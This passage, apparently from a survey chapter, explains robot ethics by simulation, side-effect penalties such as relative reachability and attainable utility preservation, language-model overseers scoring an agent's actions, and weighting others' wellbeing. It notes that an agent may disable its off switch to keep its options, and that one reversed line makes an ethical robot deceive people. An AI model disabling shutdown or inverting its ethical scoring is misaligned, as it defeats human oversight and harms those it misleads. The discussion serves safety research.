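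For comparison, the same robot also drove straight toward the far end without the engine, using only its short-range sensors to avoid collisions. Each version made 54 runs with real robots, from matching starting positions.

| Average over 54 real runs | Sensors only | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time unsafe | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

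The engine cut the unsafe time by more than 90%, but the robot travelled 37% further and took 61% longer. Winfield (2018) writes in a later review, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, that the likelihood of another robot coming too close "falls to zero" and calls the extra distance relatively small. The table of results doesn't quite support either description. Even in the 88 purely simulated runs with the engine, the unsafe time was 0.35%.

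The conditions were also very favourable. A motion-capture system gave the robot everyone's position, and the simulator ran the same control code as the five wanderers, which would not be possible with human pedestrians. Blum and colleagues compare the wanderers to people absorbed in their smartphones and present the experiment as a proof of concept.

Blum and colleagues' experience with the horizon probably applies to more realistic robots too. If the horizon is too short, the robot has no time to get out of the way. If it is too long, prediction errors build up until nearly every simulated future contains a close encounter, and an engine that rejects all of these would leave the robot unable to act. They therefore let the horizon vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds for each action. After a safe result, the engine lengthened the horizon by 50% for the next cycle. After a dangerous one, it shortened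 the horizon by 20% and immediately simulated the action again. They also suggest giving less weight to dangers further in the future, as a discount factor does for rewards.

Modelling others as inattentive causes a different problem when they are also making predictions. Winfield describes five runs in which two robots, each with its own simulation engine, approached each other head-on. They passed smoothly in four runs. In the other, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned into the same space and kept moving into each other's way, as people sometimes do on pavements.

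### Orders and dangerous places

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) applied the idea to humanoid NAO robots and added orders. One robot had an "ethical layer" that simulated and scored its options, and a second robot played the human. The arena contained two locations, A and B, one of them dangerous. The first robot's controller used the human's gaze direction to predict which location the human was heading for. It then gave the ethical layer up to five destinations to evaluate: A, B and three points on the human's predicted path.

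The ethical layer scored safety, for the human and the robot alike, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$I=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d-0.25)}}$$

Here *d* is the predicted final distance from the dangerous location, in metres. Safety is about 0.08 at the location, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the human's safety is 0.75 or less, meaning the human would end up within about 36 cm of the danger, the action's score equals the human's safety. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's safety and, more heavily, on whether the robot obeys any order from the human.

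Vanderelst and Winfield designed the scoring to reproduce Asimov's three laws of robotics, in which protecting humans comes before obedience and obedience comes before self-preservation. They tested it in four experiments:

1. The robot's default destination was the dangerous location. The human stood still and gave no order. The robot went to the safe location instead.
2. The human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous location, and the robot obeyed.
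3. The human walked towards danger. The robot intercepted it, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the human got.
4. The human walked towards danger after ordering the robot to go elsewhere. The robot ignored the order until it had stopped the human, then carried it out.

All four experiments used the same code and differed only in the starting goals, the order given to the robot and which location was dangerous. They show that one scoring rule can produce all these priorities. They provide much less evidence about people, because the human's wellbeing depended only on how far the human was from one spot and whether the robot obeyed.

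This version also had some protection against needless switching, because the ethical layer imposed its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 above the next best. This margin filters out small fluctuations in the scores but doesn't commit the robot to completing a rescue, and it apparently did not stop the dithering. When NAO robots later faced two humans in danger, Winfield reports, the rescuer set off towards one and then turned to the other in three of five trials.

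A robot that intercepts everyone who approaches danger would also annoy people who know what they are doing. In some experiments, Winfield and his colleagues had the robot call out a warning. If the human replied that it had understood, the robot reclassified the human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it continue. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, give the example of a home-support robot that might check that a smoker knows the risks and from then on leave her alone. They argue that simulation is good at predicting physical safety but not at establishing risks to someone's autonomy, or to privacy within a family. An engine that simulates only positions and speeds can predict that the robot will block the smoker's way to the balcony, but its output does not represent her right to go there.

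### One line of code

The same method can be used to harm people. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two locations on the floor served as response buttons, one right and one wrong. The robot had information about which was right, but the human, again played by a NAO, did not. The robot could stand still, go to either button, or point at either one. Its prediction module predicted that the human would go wherever the robot pointed.

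The robot scored each predicted outcome for the human and for itself by the final distance from the wrong button, using the same curve as before. A single line then turned these two numbers into the score *q* of the action. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in an earlier version of the paper, write out three variants of this line:

- Helpful: $q=q_{\text{human}}$
- Competitive: $q=q_{\text{robot}}$
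- Aggressive: $q=-q_{\text{human}}$

The helpful robot did nothing if the human was heading for the right button, and otherwise waved and pointed at the right one. The competitive robot went to the right button itself, even when this blocked the human's way. The aggressive robot pointed at the wrong button whenever the human was about to choose correctly, and otherwise stood still and let the human lose, even though it gained nothing by doing so.

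The three robots make the same predictions and differ only in how they weight the two outcomes. The weight on the human's outcome, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would call a caring coefficient, is 1 for the helpful robot, 0 for the competitive one and −1 for the aggressive one. The weight on the robot's own outcome is 1 for the competitive robot and 0 for the other two. The aggressive robot's trick works only because its model correctly predicts that the human will follow its advice. More accurate predictions of what people will do, and how it will turn out for them, would therefore make any robot that uses them more effective, whether it aims to help people or harm them.

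Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is "hardly surprising". They are more concerned about who might change the line, and they consider three cases:

- **A dishonest manufacturer** could build in subtle exploitation of its customers. No technical measure prevents this, though the damage to its reputation if it were caught, and published standards for ethical robot design, might discourage it.
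- **A user or technician** could choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose. The remedy is to have no adjustable ethics settings.
- **A hacker** could rewrite the rules, possibly for a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. Encryption would help, as would making each robot check its rules against a secure server, but a determined attacker could steal the keys.

If the server check fails, the 2016 version of the paper has the robot shut down, while the 2018 version has it carry on without its ethical rules. Neither response is clearly safe. If the check failed during a rescue at the hole, the 2016 robot would stop where it was, and the 2018 robot would return to its own route and let the person walk on.

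Both versions conclude that engineering cannot solve the problem and that it needs regulation and law. The 2016 version advocates ethical robots, but the 2018 version questions whether anyone should build explicit ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. It argues that a few explicit rules give an attacker one convenient place to reverse the robot's behaviour, and that a robot without such rules is harder to turn into a weapon.

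The experiment supports only part of this. It shows that an explicit score is easy to reverse, but it did not include a robot without one, so it can't show how much harder that robot would be to misuse. Leaving out the ethical score would not remove the predictions. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them, and the robot in the corridor simulated all its neighbours for its own safety. An attacker who took over either machine would already have a working model of other people's movements and would have to write the harmful objective, which took one line in the shell game.

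## Measuring side effects against what would have happened anyway

Winfield and his colleagues told their robots what to avoid: a hole, a close encounter, a wrong button. A robot in an ordinary home has no such list, so its designer needs a general measure of side effects. That takes two choices: a baseline to compare the outcome with, and a way of turning the difference into a number. Amodei and colleagues already listed the baseline as a challenge in 2016. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the two choices in their formula for the agent's total reward at each step:

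$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state at the same moment, and *d* measures how far the first deviates from the second. The weight β has to be small enough that the penalty doesn't prevent changes the task requires. For example, a robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

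### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

Imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry diner. Further along, the same belt carries a vase towards an edge, where it will fall and break. A robot earns a one-time reward for lifting the vase off the belt.

Suppose first that the baseline is the starting state. When the diner eats the sushi, the restaurant no longer matches the baseline, and the robot gets a penalty for something it didn't do. It can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away from the diner, which is the same interference as with the sandwich.

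The second option is to compare the restaurant with how it would look now if the robot had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot incurs no penalty for that. But the vase would have broken, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. It therefore scores highest by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

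*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, "stepwise inaction", which is the state that would have followed if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The penalty for lifting the vase now applies once, at the same moment as the reward, and the robot gains nothing by putting the vase back. But suppose the robot also puts a teapot on the belt to get it out of the way, and three steps later the teapot falls off and breaks. The robot is not penalized, because the teapot was still whole just after the robot put it on the belt, and when it fell, it would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing at that step.

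A world model can fix much of this. After each action, the agent uses the model to run two rollouts in which it does nothing further, one from the current state and one from the state it would be in if it had skipped the action. The teapot breaks only in the first rollout, so the robot incurs the penalty as soon as it puts the teapot on the belt.

Even with rollouts that predict later consequences, comparing each action with doing nothing at that step fails to prevent some delayed effects. In an example that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollouts correctly predict the breakage, so the agent is penalized for opening the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. The agent has already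 received the full penalty and has no reason to close the door.

The never-acted baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home. Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want this kind. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the never-acted baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. In the restaurant, the designer would reward the robot at every step for which the vase is off the belt, so the robot would lose reward by putting it back. That seems a fair demand on the designer, since keeping the vase off the belt is part of the robot's task.

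Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a moving car, because it leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car brings the agent no penalty. Random events also complicate the choice of baseline. Suppose a visitor may come into the room, with a 10% chance of knocking over the vase. The robot should neither stop her if she is going to knock it over nor break the vase itself if she isn't. The right baseline is therefore what would have happened on this particular occasion, not an average over all possible visits. A simulator can replay the same random numbers with and without the robot, but real events can't be replayed this way.

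### Three measures of change

The simplest measure of change is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This produces the uniform penalty, which is the same for a broken egg and a burning kitchen.

*Relative reachability*, from the 2018 paper, considers every state the agent might want to reach. The reachability $R(x;y)$ of state *y* from state *x* is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks by a factor γ for each step it needs, and is 0 if it can never get there. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

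$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is Turner and colleagues' method. It replaces the states with a set of other goals, each with its own reward function, and penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

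$Q_i$ is the Q-value for goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The denominator removes the effect of the arbitrary units of the goals' rewards. The goals can be random.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. When someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch preserves its ability to pursue almost any goal.

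*Future-task reward* is the 2020 paper's payment for keeping possible future tasks achievable. At the end of the current task, the agent receives

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is *i*, and $N_i$ is the number of steps that task would take from the actual state *s* or the baseline state *s′*. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the agent gets no extra reward for making a task easier than it would have been by default.

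### One vase, by hand

Take a world that contains a single vase, which can be in its place, pushed aside or broken. In one step, the robot can push it aside, push it back, or break it from either position. Nobody can mend it. Ignore where the robot is standing and let γ be 0.9. The reachabilities are:

| | To "in place" | To "aside" | To "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From "in place"** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
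| **From "aside"** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **From "broken"** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the vase in its place. For relative reachability, subtract the row for the new state from the first row, replace negative numbers with 0, and average:

- Pushed aside: (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.033
- Broken: (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.633

The penalty for breaking the vase is 19 times the penalty for pushing it aside. In the small room described earlier, where going around the vase carries a penalty of 0.02, a weight of 0.04 would be enough to make breaking it worse than going around. The penalty would then be 0.025 for breaking the vase and about 0.001 for pushing it aside.

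In a simple version of attainable utility, the agent has three other goals, one for each condition of the vase, and gets a reward of 1 when it first achieves each goal. The values of these goals are the numbers in the table. Averaging the absolute changes in value gives a penalty of 0.067 for pushing the vase aside and 0.667 for breaking it. The penalty for breaking the vase is slightly higher than before because breaking it also makes the goal of having a broken vase easier to achieve.

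With the three future tasks equally likely and β equal to 1, the reward is 0.933 if the robot leaves the vase alone, 0.9 if it pushes the vase aside and 0.3 if it breaks the vase. Compared with leaving the vase alone, pushing it again loses 0.033 and breaking it loses 0.633. The losses match because the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability whenever nothing in the world happens by chance.

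Relative reachability does increase with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose the room contains many such vases, and γ is 1 so that delays are ignored. Each vase has three possible conditions, and breaking it leaves only one, so breaking *k* vases makes 1 − (1/3)^*k* of all states unreachable. That is 0.667 for one vase, 0.889 for two and 0.996 for five. A robot that has broken five vases out of a hundred would therefore incur almost no further penalty for breaking the other 95. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could be learned from human feedback. That might help, but the measure would then depend on people's preferences.

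### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these measures between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, where an agent moves between a few dozen squares. The results are old, but they show clearly which design choice causes which failure.

In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each measure and scored the agents from 0 (the bad behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), averaging over 20 runs. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 in the sushi restaurant, because the agent took the food away. With the never-acted baseline, relative reachability with discounting scored 0 in the vase world, because the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three main worlds. The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best score, which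 the agent never saw. These results are therefore best cases, because a designer who can't measure side effects can't tune the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with 30 random goals. The agent used a perfect world model to plan nine steps ahead. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 from a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

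| Desired behaviour | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't push a crate into a corner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't bump into a person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't disable its off-switch | Yes | No | No |
| Doesn't put a rescued vase back on the belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doesn't stop a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AUP's advantage over relative reachability may come from the version of relative reachability tested, which used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted absolute changes. Surprisingly, they also found that five random goals were enough to protect the crate, even though a random goal is unlikely to resemble "don't push crates into corners". Their explanation is that an action that ruins one goal tends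 to ruin many others.

The main obstacle was scaling these methods to larger environments. Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and the exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On the same puzzle, a learned approximation left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck per game, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a much larger test environment and said that both relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in one like it. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells. The environment has billions of states, and disturbing one cell can change a whole pattern many steps later.

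In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in the game SafeLife. Their agents earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward and stood for everything people would want left alone. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a game with where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern added about 4 points to the side effect score.

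Thirty random goals would have taken far too long to learn in a world this size, so the agent had only one, which it acquired in stages:

1. It moved at random for 100,000 steps, while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number.
2. That number became the reward for the extra goal, and the agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for it.
3. It then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

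Nobody chose the number to mean anything in particular. The comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |
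| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It disturbed fewer green cells than the AUP agent in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but it earned less reward in all four tasks. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. However, the main tests used the same eight environments each agent had trained in. When Turner and colleagues gave the agent a new environment in every game, on the easiest task, it still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent, though the number tended to rise. The method was also sensitive to its settings. With a weight much above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. It performed worse with four or eight goals than with one, although more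 goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

### From random goals to language-model overseers

A language-model agent that works through a computer has no table of Q-values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to such agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from several "overseers", which can be smaller language models. For each candidate action, the system calculates how much each overseer's score differs from the score that overseer gives a cautious baseline action, and adds up the differences. It multiplies this sum by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the agent's own rating of the action.

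The system also adjusts λ as it runs, so λ doesn't have to be chosen in advance. After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the user will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η and α both at 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm doesn't exceed α if the baseline action is always harmless and the overseers score every other action differently from it.

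They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which the player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 watched for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, and breaches of autonomy and trust. The baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. In one game, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

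| Accepted rate | Actual violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The system came close to its targets, and at the 15% target it reduced violations without lowering reward. In a separate test on software tasks, the rate of unsafe code also stayed near the target. But another copy of Sonnet decided what counted as a violation, and the system needs such a verdict after every action, when any harm has already happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes.

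Their penalty also measures something different from AUP's. The overseers' ratings treat lying and stealing as wrong, whereas the random goals in SafeLife reflected no one's values. AUP's absolute differences suit these ratings poorly, because an action rated far above the baseline incurs the same penalty as one rated equally far below it.

### Whose options?

Relative reachability, AUP in its original form and future-task reward all measure what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues objected to this in 2021, and researchers still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) says that the futures these methods protect are "the agent's own options". *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) describes AUP in similar terms and proposes preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene instead.

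One of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds has a factory with a single key. Suppose an agent finishes its work there and keeps the key, so nobody else can get in. The agent can put the key back at any time, so every state is still reachable, and relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of 0. Discounting would add a small penalty for the steps it takes to return the key, but that penalty would be the same whether or not anyone else needed the key.

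The opposite error is just as easy to make. When a robot mops a floor, it washes the mud down the drain, so every state with that mud on the floor becomes unreachable. If the mud could be in place, pushed aside or gone, the calculation would be the same as for the vase and would again give a penalty of 0.633.

These measures treat people only as part of the surroundings. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, the agent avoids bumping into a person because that would remove them from the grid and change how well the agent can pursue its random goals. It would avoid a pacing vacuum cleaner for the same reason. A scald that heals in a week may go unpenalised because it leaves the agent's options unchanged. A worse problem is that AUP can penalise a rescue. If a person is walking towards a hole and would fall in if the agent did nothing, saving her changes the outcome, which AUP can count as a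 side effect.

The main reply is that generic measures need no knowledge of anyone's preferences. Turner and colleagues imagine a correct objective that includes everything the designers care about, such as not injuring workers or spilling paint. Nobody can write this objective down, but it is one more goal the agent might later have to pursue. If actions that make many random goals harder to achieve usually make this one harder too, the agent can protect it without knowing what it is. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prefer to use other people's value functions, but somebody has to find out what those are, and they leave open how to do this.

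This reply works well for lasting damage that interferes with many activities, such as a wrecked machine or a fire. It works much less well for harm that is brief, that the agent could undo but the victim can't, or that matters to only one person. Generic measures therefore seem most useful for catching damage nobody thought to list, alongside a separate estimate of how people fare. Tong and colleagues' agent has both, and uses random rewards for the generic measure. The designer of such an agent still has to set the generic penalty low enough that it doesn't stop the agent from pulling someone back from the hole.

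## Estimating what an outcome is worth to someone else

Before an agent can decide whether to pull someone back from the hole, it must estimate how much the fall would harm her. In the formula for the agent's score, this estimate is *W*, the predicted change in other people's wellbeing. Researchers have tried to derive it from the agent's own values, the values of the people affected, and the options those people still have.

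### Swapping places

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". Their agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns Q-values from experience, with a second network added. Its inputs are its own rewards, the other's position, and a routine that redraws the scene with the two of them in each other's place. After each action, the program does the following:

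1. It updates the first network, which holds the agent's ordinary Q-values.
2. It builds the swapped state, in which the agent stands where the other is.
3. It looks up how much reward the first network predicts from there, and takes this as the value of the real situation to the other.
4. It trains the second network towards a weighted average of the two values.

$$Q_{\text{emp}}(s,a)\leftarrow\sigma\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]+(1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

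The weight σ measures how selfish the agent is. At 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at 0 it uses only its estimate of the other's value. The agent always takes the action that scores highest in the second network.

In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The game ended if the robot was harmed, and a harmed cat left the grid. The cat was the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot did well by harming it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often and still learned to survive, though more slowly.

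In the second test, the robot and a person who moved at random collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1, and every further one was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4, while a split of five and four is worth 7.4 combined. A selfishness of 0.5 produced the most equal division. At 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the person.

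Both tests suit the method, because the robot and the cat can harm each other in the same way and the batteries are worth the same to both. Bussmann and colleagues wrote the swapping routine by hand, and it had the cat's position even when the cat was out of the robot's view. The formula also assumes that the cat will act as well as a trained robot would in its place, so it probably underestimates the danger to a cat that wanders at random.

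### An estimate with the wrong sign

Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. Suppose a charging plate on the floor is worth 10 to the robot but gives a cat a shock worth −10. The robot can finish its job for a value of 5. It can also herd the cat onto the plate first, which lowers the value of the job to 4. With a selfishness of 0.5 and no discounting, the scores are:

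| | Robot's estimate | Using the cat's real value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cat alone | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Herd it onto the plate | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 |

So the robot herds the cat onto the plate, and the cat gets a shock. This happens at any selfishness below about 0.91. A completely selfish robot would leave the cat alone, because herding lowers its own reward by 1 and brings it nothing. The apparent benefit of herding grows as selfishness falls, so giving more weight to others does more harm when the estimate has the wrong sign.

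Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the agent could project only its negative rewards onto others, which they call the silver rule. The robot would then have no reason to herd the cat, but it would also have no reason to avoid shoving the cat onto the plate if that were the quickest way past. They also suggest that the other could signal when something bad has happened to it, or that the agent could learn the other's preferences from its behaviour. The last two look more promising because they give the robot information about the cat that its own experience doesn't contain.

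People also have trouble estimating what an outcome is worth to someone else. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone else's perspective makes their judgements of that person more accurate. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting fake smiles and lies, and predicting a spouse's preferences. Most people expected the instruction to help, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. If anything, it lowered accuracy overall, and it sometimes raised confidence. People relied less on their own view, but what they used instead was no more accurate. In the final experiment, talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

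Imagining itself in someone else's place gives an agent no new information about them. Asking could, but a robot can't question a cat, and questioning a person before every action would wear them out. A designer may therefore want a substitute for the person's answers, such as a language model's imitation of them.

### Using the other's own values

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the swap by giving the agent value functions that belong to others. The agent has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The list can describe several people, several guesses about one person, or a mixture. In the basic set-up, the agent finishes its task first and the others act afterwards. On its last step, which leads to the final state *s′*, its reward is

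$$r(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s')$$

On earlier steps it receives only the first term. Here $r_1$ is the task reward, $F(s')$ is what the final state is worth to others, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the caring coefficients. There are four versions of *F*:

- Average: $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$.
- Worst case: the lowest $V(s')$ of any value function whose probability is above zero.
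- No worsening: $\sum_V P(V)\min\bigl(V(s'),V(s_0)\bigr)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Losses count in full and improvements count for nothing.
- Worst-off person: the average for each person separately, multiplied by that person's own coefficient, and then the lowest of the results.

Suppose a robot has finished with a trolley that Ana and Ben will need next, and can leave it in one of four places. The values below are minus the number of minutes each person would need to fetch it. Ben has a 90% chance of being in the workshop and a 10% chance of being in the annex, and both people count equally. Bold marks the best place under each version.

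| Trolley left | Ana | Ben, workshop | Ben, annex | Average | Worst case | No worsening | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −3 | −7 | −7 | −5 | −7 | **−5** | −7 |
| Ana's desk | −1 | −8 | −8 | **−4.5** | −8 | −5.5 | −8 |
| Corridor | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | **−6** | −6.5 | −6 |
| Loading bay | −5 | −4 | −12 | −4.9 | −12 | −6.25 | **−5** |

The worst-case version rules out the loading bay because Ben might be in the annex, and would do so even if the chance were one in a million. The worst-off version first averages over Ben's two possible days, so it allows that risk. The no-worsening version leaves the trolley where it was, and would do so even if moving it saved Ana an hour and took a minute of Ben's time.

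Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the first three versions lead to different behaviour in a gridworld where several agents want to play with the same doll. With the average, the acting agent left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst case, it minimised the doll's distance from whoever was furthest away. With no worsening, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off.

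When values are positive, a higher coefficient in the worst-off formula makes the agent less likely to help the person it applies to. If Ana's value is 10 with a coefficient of 1, and Ben's is 4 with a coefficient of 3, the weighted values are 10 and 12. The agent then tries to help Ana, although Ben is worse off and has the higher coefficient. With negative values, as in the trolley example, a higher coefficient gives a person more priority, as intended.

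Rewarding the agent for others' welfare only at the end creates another problem. If the agent expects *F* to be very negative, it can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step gives it a negative reward, and at least one policy is certain to finish. Under these conditions, going on forever would bring an unlimited penalty.

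### One key, two agents

A payment at the end does nothing for people who work alongside the agent. For that case, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add the others' expected rewards to the agent's own at every step, each multiplied by a coefficient. They tested this in the gridworld with the single factory key, where two agents each had to collect the key, wood and a hammer, make a box in the factory, and leave. The second agent followed a fixed routine and lost 100 if it could not complete its task. With the first agent's weight on itself fixed at 1, the rewards were:

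| Weight on the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 point worse off and the second agent 90 points better off, so it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. Letting the second agent go first leaves the first agent 8 points worse off and the second 8 points better off, so it requires a weight above 1. A weight just above 1/90 is therefore enough to achieve the whole improvement in the total, and a weight above 1 only moves 8 points from the first agent to the second.

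Too much concern can be wasteful. In a related experiment, the second agent arrived after the first had left. At high weights, the first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second agent, which could have fetched them itself with the same effort or less. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle weight.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

The coefficients can also differ from person to person. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' gridworlds, three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them, who loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and the other walker a coefficient of 1. If it gives the owner a coefficient of 0, it cuts through the garden. If it gives the owner 1, it walks around. If it gives the owner 10, it builds a fence,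 losing 50 points, so that the other walker has to take the long way too.

The fence saves the owner 20 by keeping the other walker out, but it carries a penalty of 50 plus that walker's extra steps. The agent will therefore build it if the owner's coefficient is somewhat above 2.5. Whether the coefficient should be 2 or 3 depends on how much the owner's annoyance matters compared with other people's time, which the experiment can't determine.

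Nobody can discover the right scale for a person's rewards just by watching what she chooses, because multiplying all of them by ten leaves her best policy the same. But the scale does change the weighted sum. If the owner's loss were 200 instead of 20, a coefficient of 1 might be enough to get the fence built. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest that the caring coefficients could put everyone on a common scale, but acknowledge that appropriate values may be hard to find.

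Rescaling everybody's values to run from 0 to 1 would give a person whose best and worst outcomes differ by a cup of coffee as much weight as a person whose life is at stake. Helping whoever is worst off still requires comparing people, because the agent has to know whether Ana's −5 is really worse than Ben's −4.8. A rule that nobody may end up worse off than before avoids this problem, since it compares each person only with herself. But that rule would forbid moving the trolley to any of the other three places, and it doesn't help the agent choose when every available action hurts someone.

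Some comparisons between people are possible. Hardly anyone doubts that one person's broken leg is worse than another's missed bus. That judgement comes from general knowledge about human lives, which the formula doesn't contain, so a designer has to build it into the coefficients.

The same four researchers later argued in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) that consideration for others' future wellbeing and agency can promote a form of pluralistic alignment. Pluralistic alignment means keeping an AI system's behaviour in harmony with diverse human values and perspectives. A list of different value functions allows for disagreement, but when the owner wants a fence and the walker doesn't, the coefficients still determine who gets their way.

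### Keeping options open

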